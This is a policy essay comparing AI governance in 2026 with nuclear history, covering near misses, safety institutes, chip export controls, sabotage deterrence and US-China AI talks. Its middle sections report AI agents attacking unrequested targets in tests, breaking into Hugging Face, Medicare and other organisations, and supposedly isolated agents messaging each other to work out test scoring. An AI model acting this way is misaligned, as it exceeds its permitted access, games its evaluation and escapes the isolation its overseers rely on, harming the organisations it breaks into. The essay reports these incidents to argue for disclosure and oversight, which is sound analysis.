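In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan tested two theories about whether organisations can run dangerous technology safely. One group of scholars, studying aircraft carriers and air traffic control, had argued that organisations can do so almost without serious error if leaders put safety first, build in backups, train constantly and learn from mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought serious accidents were bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little time to correct an error. Sagan considered the American nuclear forces a favourable case for the first theory, because they had ample money,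 strict discipline and strong reasons to be careful.

Instead he found a series of near misses, several of them during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. On the night of 25 October a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring wrongly set off the signal for pilots to go to war. Fighters with nuclear weapons were about to take off when an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. The next day the Air Force launched a test missile from a base in California, as scheduled, although it had just put nuclear warheads on other missiles there. Soviet observers could have taken the launch for an attack.

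Sagan also found that safety devices could cause trouble themselves, since each added alarm can go off falsely. The forces learned less from near misses than the optimists expected. Commanders tended to treat an averted disaster as proof that the system worked, and secrecy and fear of blame kept the details from others.

A little arithmetic shows how weak the clean record is as evidence. If the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion in any year is p, the chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. For the 81 years from 1945 to 2026:

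| Assumed risk per year | Chance of 81 years without an explosion |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 3% | 8% |

The risk has surely changed over time, but the same reasoning applies to its average. An average risk of 1 per cent a year would be intolerable for a weapon that can destroy a city, yet it would still leave a nearly even chance of having had no accidental nuclear explosion so far. The Pentagon has listed 32 serious accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. If each had carried a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been about a one in five chance that none of them caused one.

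In January 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps needed to explode, and a government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented it. The bomb had several safeguards so that one would hold if the others failed, and one did. But similar switches had proved unreliable in other incidents, and the weapons laboratories later designed much stronger safeguards, which suggests that they did not trust the old ones.

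Almost any near miss can count as a failure of the system or as a success for its last safeguard, which weakens Sagan's method. He makes a strong case that luck played a part, but no one can say how large a part. A government should therefore not treat a few years without an accident as proof that its AI developers are safe. It needs reports of their near misses, which the public would not otherwise hear about.

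### The AI safety institutes after 2025

The American and British AI safety institutes, which test frontier models, both got new names and duties in 2025. Britain's AISI gained a team to study criminal uses of AI, and ministers said it would no longer work on bias or free speech. In June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

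CAISI is supposed to be the industry's main contact in government. It tests American models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers under voluntary agreements, looks for hidden weaknesses in foreign ones, and helps resist regulation abroad that the administration considers burdensome. It is part of the Commerce Department, whose purpose is to promote American business. This combination of testing and promotion resembles the AEC's mixture of duties, but the AEC could refuse a licence, while CAISI has no power to stop a company from releasing a model.

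New names do not prove that the tests got worse. Concentrating on cyberattacks looks reasonable after the break-ins of 2026, and AISI still publishes results that developers would rather not see. In September 2026 it reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the safeguards against cyber misuse switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). The figure for an earlier OpenAI model was 6.3 per cent. The AEC's safety panel could not count on publishing such unwelcome advice until Congress acted. But AISI relies on companies for access, and a company that disliked its findings could stop cooperating.

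### How the break-ins of 2026 became public

In the best-known AI incident of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face was the first to report it, disclosing a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). If Hugging Face had kept quiet to protect its reputation, the public might have learned of the attack much later.

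OpenAI then let outsiders examine what had happened. On 26 August 2026, METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

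Other developers can use these findings to check whether their own agents have found a way to communicate, and whether a scoring system gives agents a reason to break into something. Chernobyl's operators never received a comparable explanation of the fault at Ignalina. But METR had no legal power to demand evidence and could investigate only because OpenAI agreed.

Notice of another breach came late. In September 2026 Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, revealed that an OpenAI agent had hacked Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*). Investigators sometimes need a delay to find out what an intruder reached and to fix the vulnerability, but people whose health or payment records were exposed can't watch for fraud until somebody tells them. An organisation that hasn't noticed a break-in depends on the developer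 to report it, and the developer has reasons to delay, including the two in the AEC memo of 1947, lawsuits and bad publicity.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). That three-month delay is far shorter than the 25 years of silence about Bondarenko, but it is long for an industry where open models catch up with closed ones in four months.

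None of these incidents shows that the nuclear framing made companies less open. Firms hid embarrassing failures long before anyone called AI a second Manhattan Project, and in 2026 they disclosed several serious ones. The framing would affect openness more if the government took over the work.

### What would a classified programme have disclosed?

If the agents had belonged to a secret government project, Hugging Face could still have announced a break-in, because a victim doesn't need permission to say it was attacked. But the public might never have learned who did it. METR could not have published its findings without official clearance, and other developers would have missed the warning about agents that communicate.

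In 2008 malicious software spread from a memory stick into the US military's classified networks, and the Pentagon did not officially confirm the breach until 2010. It had a reasonable motive for waiting, since an early announcement would have told the attackers what the defenders knew. The delay was about two years, compared with three days for Hugging Face's announcement and about six weeks for METR's investigation.

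The rules on classification are stricter than they were in 1947. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to hide a crime, an error or an embarrassment. But presidents had limited classification to national security since 1951, and the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that officials still kept secrets for public relations reasons. They also told researchers that information was not classified but that they should keep it from the press. An official who wants to hide a failed AI test can nearly always say truthfully that a description of it would interest a foreign intelligence service.

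A classified programme might have contained the agents better. Agents on a network with no physical connection to the internet could not have attacked Hugging Face. The staff would have had background checks, and a strong safety director in Rickover's position could have stopped the tests without worrying about customers. But OpenAI's agents were also supposed to be isolated, and the 2008 memory stick got past a physical gap. Secrecy also has no effect on how well engineers configure a test.

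A containment failure could be worse in a military project, which would probably train some of its agents to attack foreign networks. If those agents escaped and got into a Chinese power company's systems, Beijing would have little reason to believe it was an accident, much as Moscow would have had trouble interpreting the missile test of October 1962.

Besides Rickover's discipline, a secret project would therefore need inspectors with security clearances who did not work for the people running it, and a fixed deadline for telling any outsider whose systems it had damaged. Congress could require both. The advisory committee advised that where secrecy is justified and citizens are at risk, the government should keep full records so that it can account for its actions later.

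Aviation offers a model for collecting reports of near misses from private developers. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early after its crew misunderstood an instruction, and it hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly escaped. That airline warned its own pilots but not its competitors'. In 1976 the government set up a confidential system in which pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them and shares the lessons without naming anyone. AI engineers could report escapes and failed safeguards in the same way, provided that the body receiving the reports neither promotes the industry nor buys from it.

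## Can rivals agree on limits to a technology both call vital?

The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on how to control the atomic bomb in 1946, when only the United States had it. They signed their first limits on nuclear weapons in 1963, when each could destroy some of the other's cities. The agreements made the rivalry safer but did not end it, since both countries kept building weapons.

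### From the Acheson-Lilienthal report to the Baruch Plan

In January 1946, with Soviet support, the United Nations created a commission to propose controls on atomic energy. Dean Acheson, the American under-secretary of state, asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, led them, and Robert Oppenheimer supplied much of the science.

The consultants proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. They rejected a simple ban policed by inspectors because a country could build mines and reactors for electricity and later use them for bombs. Under their plan, inspectors would not have to guess at anyone's intentions, since any uranium mine under national control would be a violation. The consultants thought that if a government seized the authority's plants, other countries would have a year or more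 before that government could use a bomb.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. He presented this version to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. It required other countries to open their uranium deposits to surveys and accept controls in stages, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls worked.

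Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Every country would first ban the bomb and destroy its stocks within three months, then discuss controls, and the veto would stay. On 1 July the United States tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet agreement.

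### Why the plan failed

Hatz reports that a 2025 RAND study by Boudreaux and colleagues concludes that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. The order of the steps supports this explanation, because the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium and stop its own work while the Americans still had bombs. Even after handing the bombs over, the United States would have been the only country that knew how to make them. Losing the veto would also have hurt Moscow more than Washington, because most UN members sided with the Americans.

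Another explanation is that Stalin would have rejected any plan. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and his government was unlikely to let foreigners inspect its industry. Gromyko's proposal was no fairer than Baruch's, because it would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what Soviet factories were making.

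Zaidi and Dafoe argue in their 2021 study, which Hatz reviewed, that governments and scientists had a rare chance between 1944 and 1951 to discuss ideas that would normally have looked naive, beginning with the physicist Niels Bohr's appeals to Churchill and Roosevelt. They blame the later loss of support on growing hostility between the powers, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and political manoeuvring at home. For example, Truman chose Baruch, who could reassure Congress but made the plan harder for Moscow to accept.

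A more generous American plan would have tested whether Stalin was willing to negotiate, but his bomb programme makes it doubtful that he was. An AI agreement would face the same difficulty over who moves first. A freeze on development today would preserve the American lead, but if the United States lifted its chip restrictions first, China could catch up before anyone could reliably check the rest of the deal.

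### What changed before the treaties of the 1960s

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed both leaders how slowly they communicated. One long message from Khrushchev took nearly twelve hours to reach Kennedy in translation. The Soviet ambassador later recalled giving coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct teleprinter link, known as the hotline.

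The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that US aircraft were on their way to help the ship. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed in August 1963. Negotiators had wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake, and telling the two apart might require an on-site inspection. The United States asked for seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. They settled for banning tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

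| Agreement | What the superpowers gave up | How they could check |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Nothing | Regular test messages |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Air samples, underwater listening and satellites |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Nuclear weapons in orbit or on the Moon | Tracking of satellites, with no inspections before launch |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Giving nuclear weapons to other countries | International inspections of members without the bomb |

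None of these agreements took away a weapon that either superpower thought it needed. Missiles on land and in submarines were more useful than bombs in orbit. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the 1963 treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground.

Crisis, vulnerability and verification mattered to different degrees in each case. A frightening crisis was enough to produce the hotline, while the test ban also depended on the ability to detect tests and on public anger about fallout. Mutual vulnerability explains the Non-Proliferation Treaty best. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could devastate the other and both saw a benefit in keeping the bomb from everyone else. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what "AI stability" means and what they would gain from restraint.

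By this standard, the conditions for an AI treaty in 2026 were poor. The break-ins by AI agents that summer frightened officials, but nobody had come close to war over them. Washington and Beijing also had not agreed on how AI made them vulnerable to each other.

### Helping a rival to prevent accidents

Rivals can also help each other with safety without limiting their weapons. Jeffrey Ding, who co-wrote the formula for strategic assets, studied American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, including attempts that failed. According to Hatz, Ding found in his 2024 study that success depended on trust and on how complicated the technology was. One side can simply explain a simple safety measure to the other, but a complicated one requires engineers from both sides to work together, which risks revealing secrets on both sides.

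The idea behind weapon locks, that a bomb could require a code, was simple enough for Soviet engineers to understand without American blueprints. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the new American locks in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar.

Protecting nuclear material in Russia after 1991 was much more complicated. The United States paid for fences, cameras and systems to track uranium and plutonium, and its engineers needed to see the buildings. Personal contact between American and Russian weapons scientists made this easier, though Russia still limited access to its most secret sites. A similar exchange with Chinese laboratories began in the 1990s and led to a joint demonstration in Beijing in 1998. It collapsed soon afterwards, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American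 weapon designs.

AI companies and governments can already share the simplest lessons. METR's published account of how OpenAI's agents communicated is as useful to an engineer in Hangzhou as to one in California. Containment software and dangerous-capability tests would be harder to share, because using them properly could require giving outsiders access to a model. Hatz notes that some researchers have proposed an AI version of weapon locks. Whether rivals could share one would depend on how much of the model they had to reveal.

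### Kennedy's Moon offer and Apollo-Soyuz

On 20 September 1963, President Kennedy proposed at the United Nations that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together, little more than two years after he had committed the United States to a landing. Apollo was becoming expensive, and the nuclear test ban had just improved relations. Khrushchev gave no formal answer. His son later said that Khrushchev had at first feared the Americans would discover how few missiles the Soviet Union had, because the same industry built its missiles and its space rockets. After Kennedy's assassination that November, Congress forbade NASA to spend money on a joint landing without congressional consent.

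The joint flight came only after the United States had won the race to the Moon. In May 1972 the two governments agreed to dock an Apollo spacecraft with a Soyuz, and the crews met in orbit on 17 July 1975. Their engineers had to design a shared docking system and, because the cabins had different air pressures, an airlock. The two sides also had to tell each other about failures. When a Soyuz launch failed in April 1975, Soviet officials told NASA within days, whereas they had kept Valentin Bondarenko's death secret.

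Apollo-Soyuz shows that technical cooperation can make a secretive rival more open, but the project depended on good political relations. Those relations worsened again in the late 1970s, and no American spacecraft docked with a Russian one until 1995, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Leaders who want to cooperate on AI safety would be wise to start before a crisis and to give engineers regular contact, so that the work can survive at least some periods of poor relations.

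### Keeping advanced chips from China

The main American strategy for AI is to deny rivals the most advanced chips. The United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that this remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

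On 16 November the US Commerce Department released a rule to close this gap. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of computing power. Splitting the work between linked data centres does not avoid the limit. A data centre that already has the chips also needs permission before it starts such a service. Operators that were already serving these customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

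The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running for three months at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 750 H100s would do roughly a tenth of the computation that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022. The rule therefore covers customers far from the frontier of AI development.

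Supporters see the rule as a fix for export controls that China had been evading. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said it would close "dangerous export control loopholes", according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access*. He and two other committee chairmen want Congress to add four more chip measures to the annual defence bill. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China's own chips are probably many years behind, in which case the controls could preserve an American advantage.

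Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule and that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China could respond by restricting rare earths and other minerals that American manufacturers need. The controls also give Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from Huawei. Bessent himself has noted that these companies order few of the H200s that Washington still lets them buy.

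The effect of the earlier export controls is hard to judge because nobody outside the Chinese AI companies knows exactly which chips they use. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese developers built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not let them buy. If he is right, the small gap between Chinese and American models is weak evidence of what China could do with only its own chips.

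### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), states would deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that came close. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state has reason to stop a rival's project because the rival could either lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps dominate everyone else.

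Sabotage could range from a covert cyberattack that spoils a training run to a missile strike on a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues consider such attacks relatively easy and say MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities and make the centres more open to outside observation.

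The decision to attack can be put as a simple calculation. Let *q* be the chance, in a state's opinion, that its rival's project will lead to disaster or domination if left alone. *L* is the loss if that happens, *w* is the chance that sabotage prevents it, and *C* is the cost of sabotage, including retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile when:

q × w × L > C, or q > C / (w × L)

The numbers below are only illustrations.

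| Situation | L | w | C | Suspicion needed before sabotage pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 50% | 10 | 20% |
| The state comes to see AI as twice as vital | 200 | 50% | 10 | 10% |
| The rival keeps good backups | 100 | 20% | 10 | 50% |
| Sabotage would probably start a war | 100 | 50% | 60 | Over 100%, so it never pays |

Calling AI vital makes the threat of an attack more credible, but it also means less suspicion is needed to justify one. That is dangerous because the suspicion could easily be wrong. Satellite images can show a data centre but not whether its chips are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. An important advance might also come from a better algorithm, with no new building to observe. Spies could learn more, but a government that finds a spy may hide its project better.

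Even the victim may struggle to identify sabotage. In July 2026 OpenAI needed several days to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. A government whose training run failed during a crisis might mistake a software error for a rival's sabotage. It might also retaliate for a real cyberattack with something worse, since states have no shared understanding of what a data centre is worth. A missile strike on a nuclear power's territory would be an act of war, so a rival might not believe a threat to carry one out.

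Mutual assured destruction deters the use of weapons that both sides already have, while MAIM is meant to stop one side from acquiring a new capability. Attacks on nuclear programmes are therefore a closer precedent. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s, but it held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but Iraq responded with a larger, secret programme. Sabotage may likewise only delay an AI project, because its developers can copy the weights and start again elsewhere.

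States might also protect data centres from attack. Hatz describes a proposal by Baum and colleagues in which the threat of retaliation for attacks on essential AI infrastructure helps rival powers coexist. This use of deterrence is almost the opposite of MAIM's, which depends on data centres remaining vulnerable. Protecting them would carry less risk of accidental war, but it would not stop a rival who was about to gain a decisive lead. The case for MAIM is therefore no stronger than the argument that such a lead is possible.

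### Counting chips to verify an agreement

Rivals would more readily accept a limit on AI development if each could check that the other was obeying it. Chips are the obvious thing to check because the largest training runs need tens of thousands of them. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep inventories of advanced chips, verify that old ones have been scrapped and add features that report a chip's location. Their aim is to keep chips from terrorists, but the same records could help verify an agreement between states.

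Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed a more detailed system in 2023. Each chip would occasionally save a small record of the model it was training. The developer would keep a log of the training run, including the data and the program. Inspectors would check whether the records on a sample of chips matched the log. A separate register would track where all the advanced chips were. The developer could keep the model's weights secret from the inspectors if both sides trusted the equipment that made the comparison.

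Monitoring chips is far better suited to catching a huge secret training run than to controlling everything a state might do with AI. Better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given result, so any limit would have to change. Chinese and American officials would also have to trust each other's chips or build checking equipment together, the kind of complicated cooperation that Ding found hardest between rivals.

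The November chip rule relies on some of the same information. Exporters must find out who owns a data centre's customers, and officials measure the computing power those customers can access. But the rule applies to one side only and gives China no view of American data centres. A treaty would have to cover both sides, and China would have to declare the chips it makes or smuggles as well as those it buys legally.

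### The September agreement

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the agreement. Neither meeting required either country to slow AI development.

Trump and Xi went somewhat further at their Washington summit in September 2026, agreeing to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Before the summit, officials had discussed sharing information about risks and warning each other early, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. According to a Chinese foreign ministry statement quoted in The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability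 in China-US ties*, the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline. The comparison is fair in that neither side gives up any capability. But officials have not said what counts as an incident or what they must tell each other. In 1967 Johnson knew what he needed to tell Moscow about the aircraft. An official whose country's AI agents had broken into a Chinese power company might not yet know that it had happened, and if they did, would have to decide whether to admit it.

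The White House said both governments had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), uses the term "artificial intelligence" throughout. The difference did not stop the agreement, but it is a reason to check American descriptions of what China has accepted against the Chinese ones.

### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department released the chip rule. It was their third meeting of the year, after Beijing in May and Washington in September (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached an important agreement on military AI.

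Bessent described the agreement between Trump and Xi in two ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later in the interview that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a small drone choosing its own target, but the second might not. The second would also allow an army to use autonomous weapons freely once a person had ordered the operation to begin.

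The Chinese account supports neither version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and make sure it "always remains under human control". He does not mention military decisions, and the report does not attribute that view to Trump either. According to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan*, Beijing said Trump welcomed cooperation on "super intelligence", but its account contained no binding agreement on AI.

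| Question | Bessent, 20 November | Chinese account, 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| Should humans control AI? | Yes, in military decisions | Yes, in general |
| Does this cover military operations? | Yes, though perhaps only major ones | Not mentioned |
| Did the presidents agree on it? | Yes | Presented as Xi's view |

The two accounts are compatible, because military AI is part of AI in general. Xi may well have accepted what Bessent described without wanting to publish it. But a promise that one side has not confirmed is easy to abandon. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons, but it was stronger because both governments had put it in writing.

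Verification would be difficult even with a signed text, because a drone that needs a human operator can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other. As with the rule against nuclear weapons in orbit, both sides already have their own reasons to comply with the understanding, since generals rarely want a machine to run major operations or start a war without them. It could still be useful if it leads officers to discuss how each side would recognise an AI error during a crisis.

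### Does calling AI vital prevent agreement?

An official who believes that AI will decide national survival has a reason to refuse limits on it. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, supports talks with China but said they "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). That position would be hard to reconcile with a binding limit on development. Members of Congress who call the American lead essential will also find it difficult to trade chips for Chinese promises.

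The belief that a technology is vital can also lead rivals to negotiate, because each fears the other's mistakes with it. Bessent worked on the incident channel before the September summit, and his department helped direct the November chip rule. He saw no contradiction, telling CNBC that competition had nothing to do with the agreement on human involvement. The superpowers had similarly signed a test ban while continuing to build missiles.

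However, the nuclear framing started neither the chip controls nor the talks with China. The controls came before it, and Biden's officials negotiated in 2024 without using it. Trump, who uses the language of dominance more freely, has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi spoke in Washington of keeping AI under human control, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Fear of losing a race gives a president less reason to negotiate than fear of the technology itself, because an agreement that protects both sides from accidents appeals to leaders only if they believe accidents could be serious.

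Treating AI as a strategic asset probably affects what kind of agreement rivals reach more than whether they reach one. Leaders can share information and promise human control without slowing their own companies. A limit on the most powerful systems would require them to give up part of what they have called vital, as the Baruch Plan would have. To accept such a limit, they would need to believe that winning the race was dangerous too, and have some way to catch a rival who cheated.

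Analysts expect the competition to continue. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Zhu Feng, a professor of international relations in Nanjing, called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest between Trump and Xi in 2026 but said it would not change America's choice to compete. The two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. The new Democratic Congress is likely to press for stricter chip controls, so the talks depend a good deal on the two presidents' personal relationship.

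### Countries outside the two powers

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that gave up the bomb could have peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. India refused to join because the treaty let five countries keep their weapons and forbade everyone else to build them. Hatz reports that plans for a "club" of advanced AI states face the same criticism, since such a club could make existing inequalities worse. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal would have members regulate their own developers, restrict chip supplies to outsiders and, to answer this criticism, share AI's benefits widely.

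The November rule singles out Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil but offers them no comparable bargain. Companies now need an American licence to send advanced chips to these countries, because Washington thinks the chips might end up in China. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports, so an American cloud provider can build a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The rule may reduce smuggling, but it also makes these countries more dependent on American companies, and that kind of dependence leads governments to want "sovereign AI".

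Other governments have few places to object. The United States has asked the G20, the group of the largest economies, not to regulate AI, according to Stan. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that Washington had cut back the G20's agenda and saw the December summit mainly as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet.

That summit was due to be held near Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026). Xi had said in September that he intended to go. But RMF24's *Nie chcieliśmy spotkania z Putinem. Czy pojawi się na szczycie G20?* reports that Trump later said only that China would be represented, without saying by whom. A fourth meeting between the presidents was therefore likely but not certain.

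Some smaller states have more influence than the summits suggest. The chip industry can't do without certain companies in the Netherlands and Taiwan, and data centres in Singapore and Malaysia serve customers from both powers. An agreement verified through compute would need these states' export records and access to their sites. In return, these states could ask for a say in the rules or a share of the computing power.
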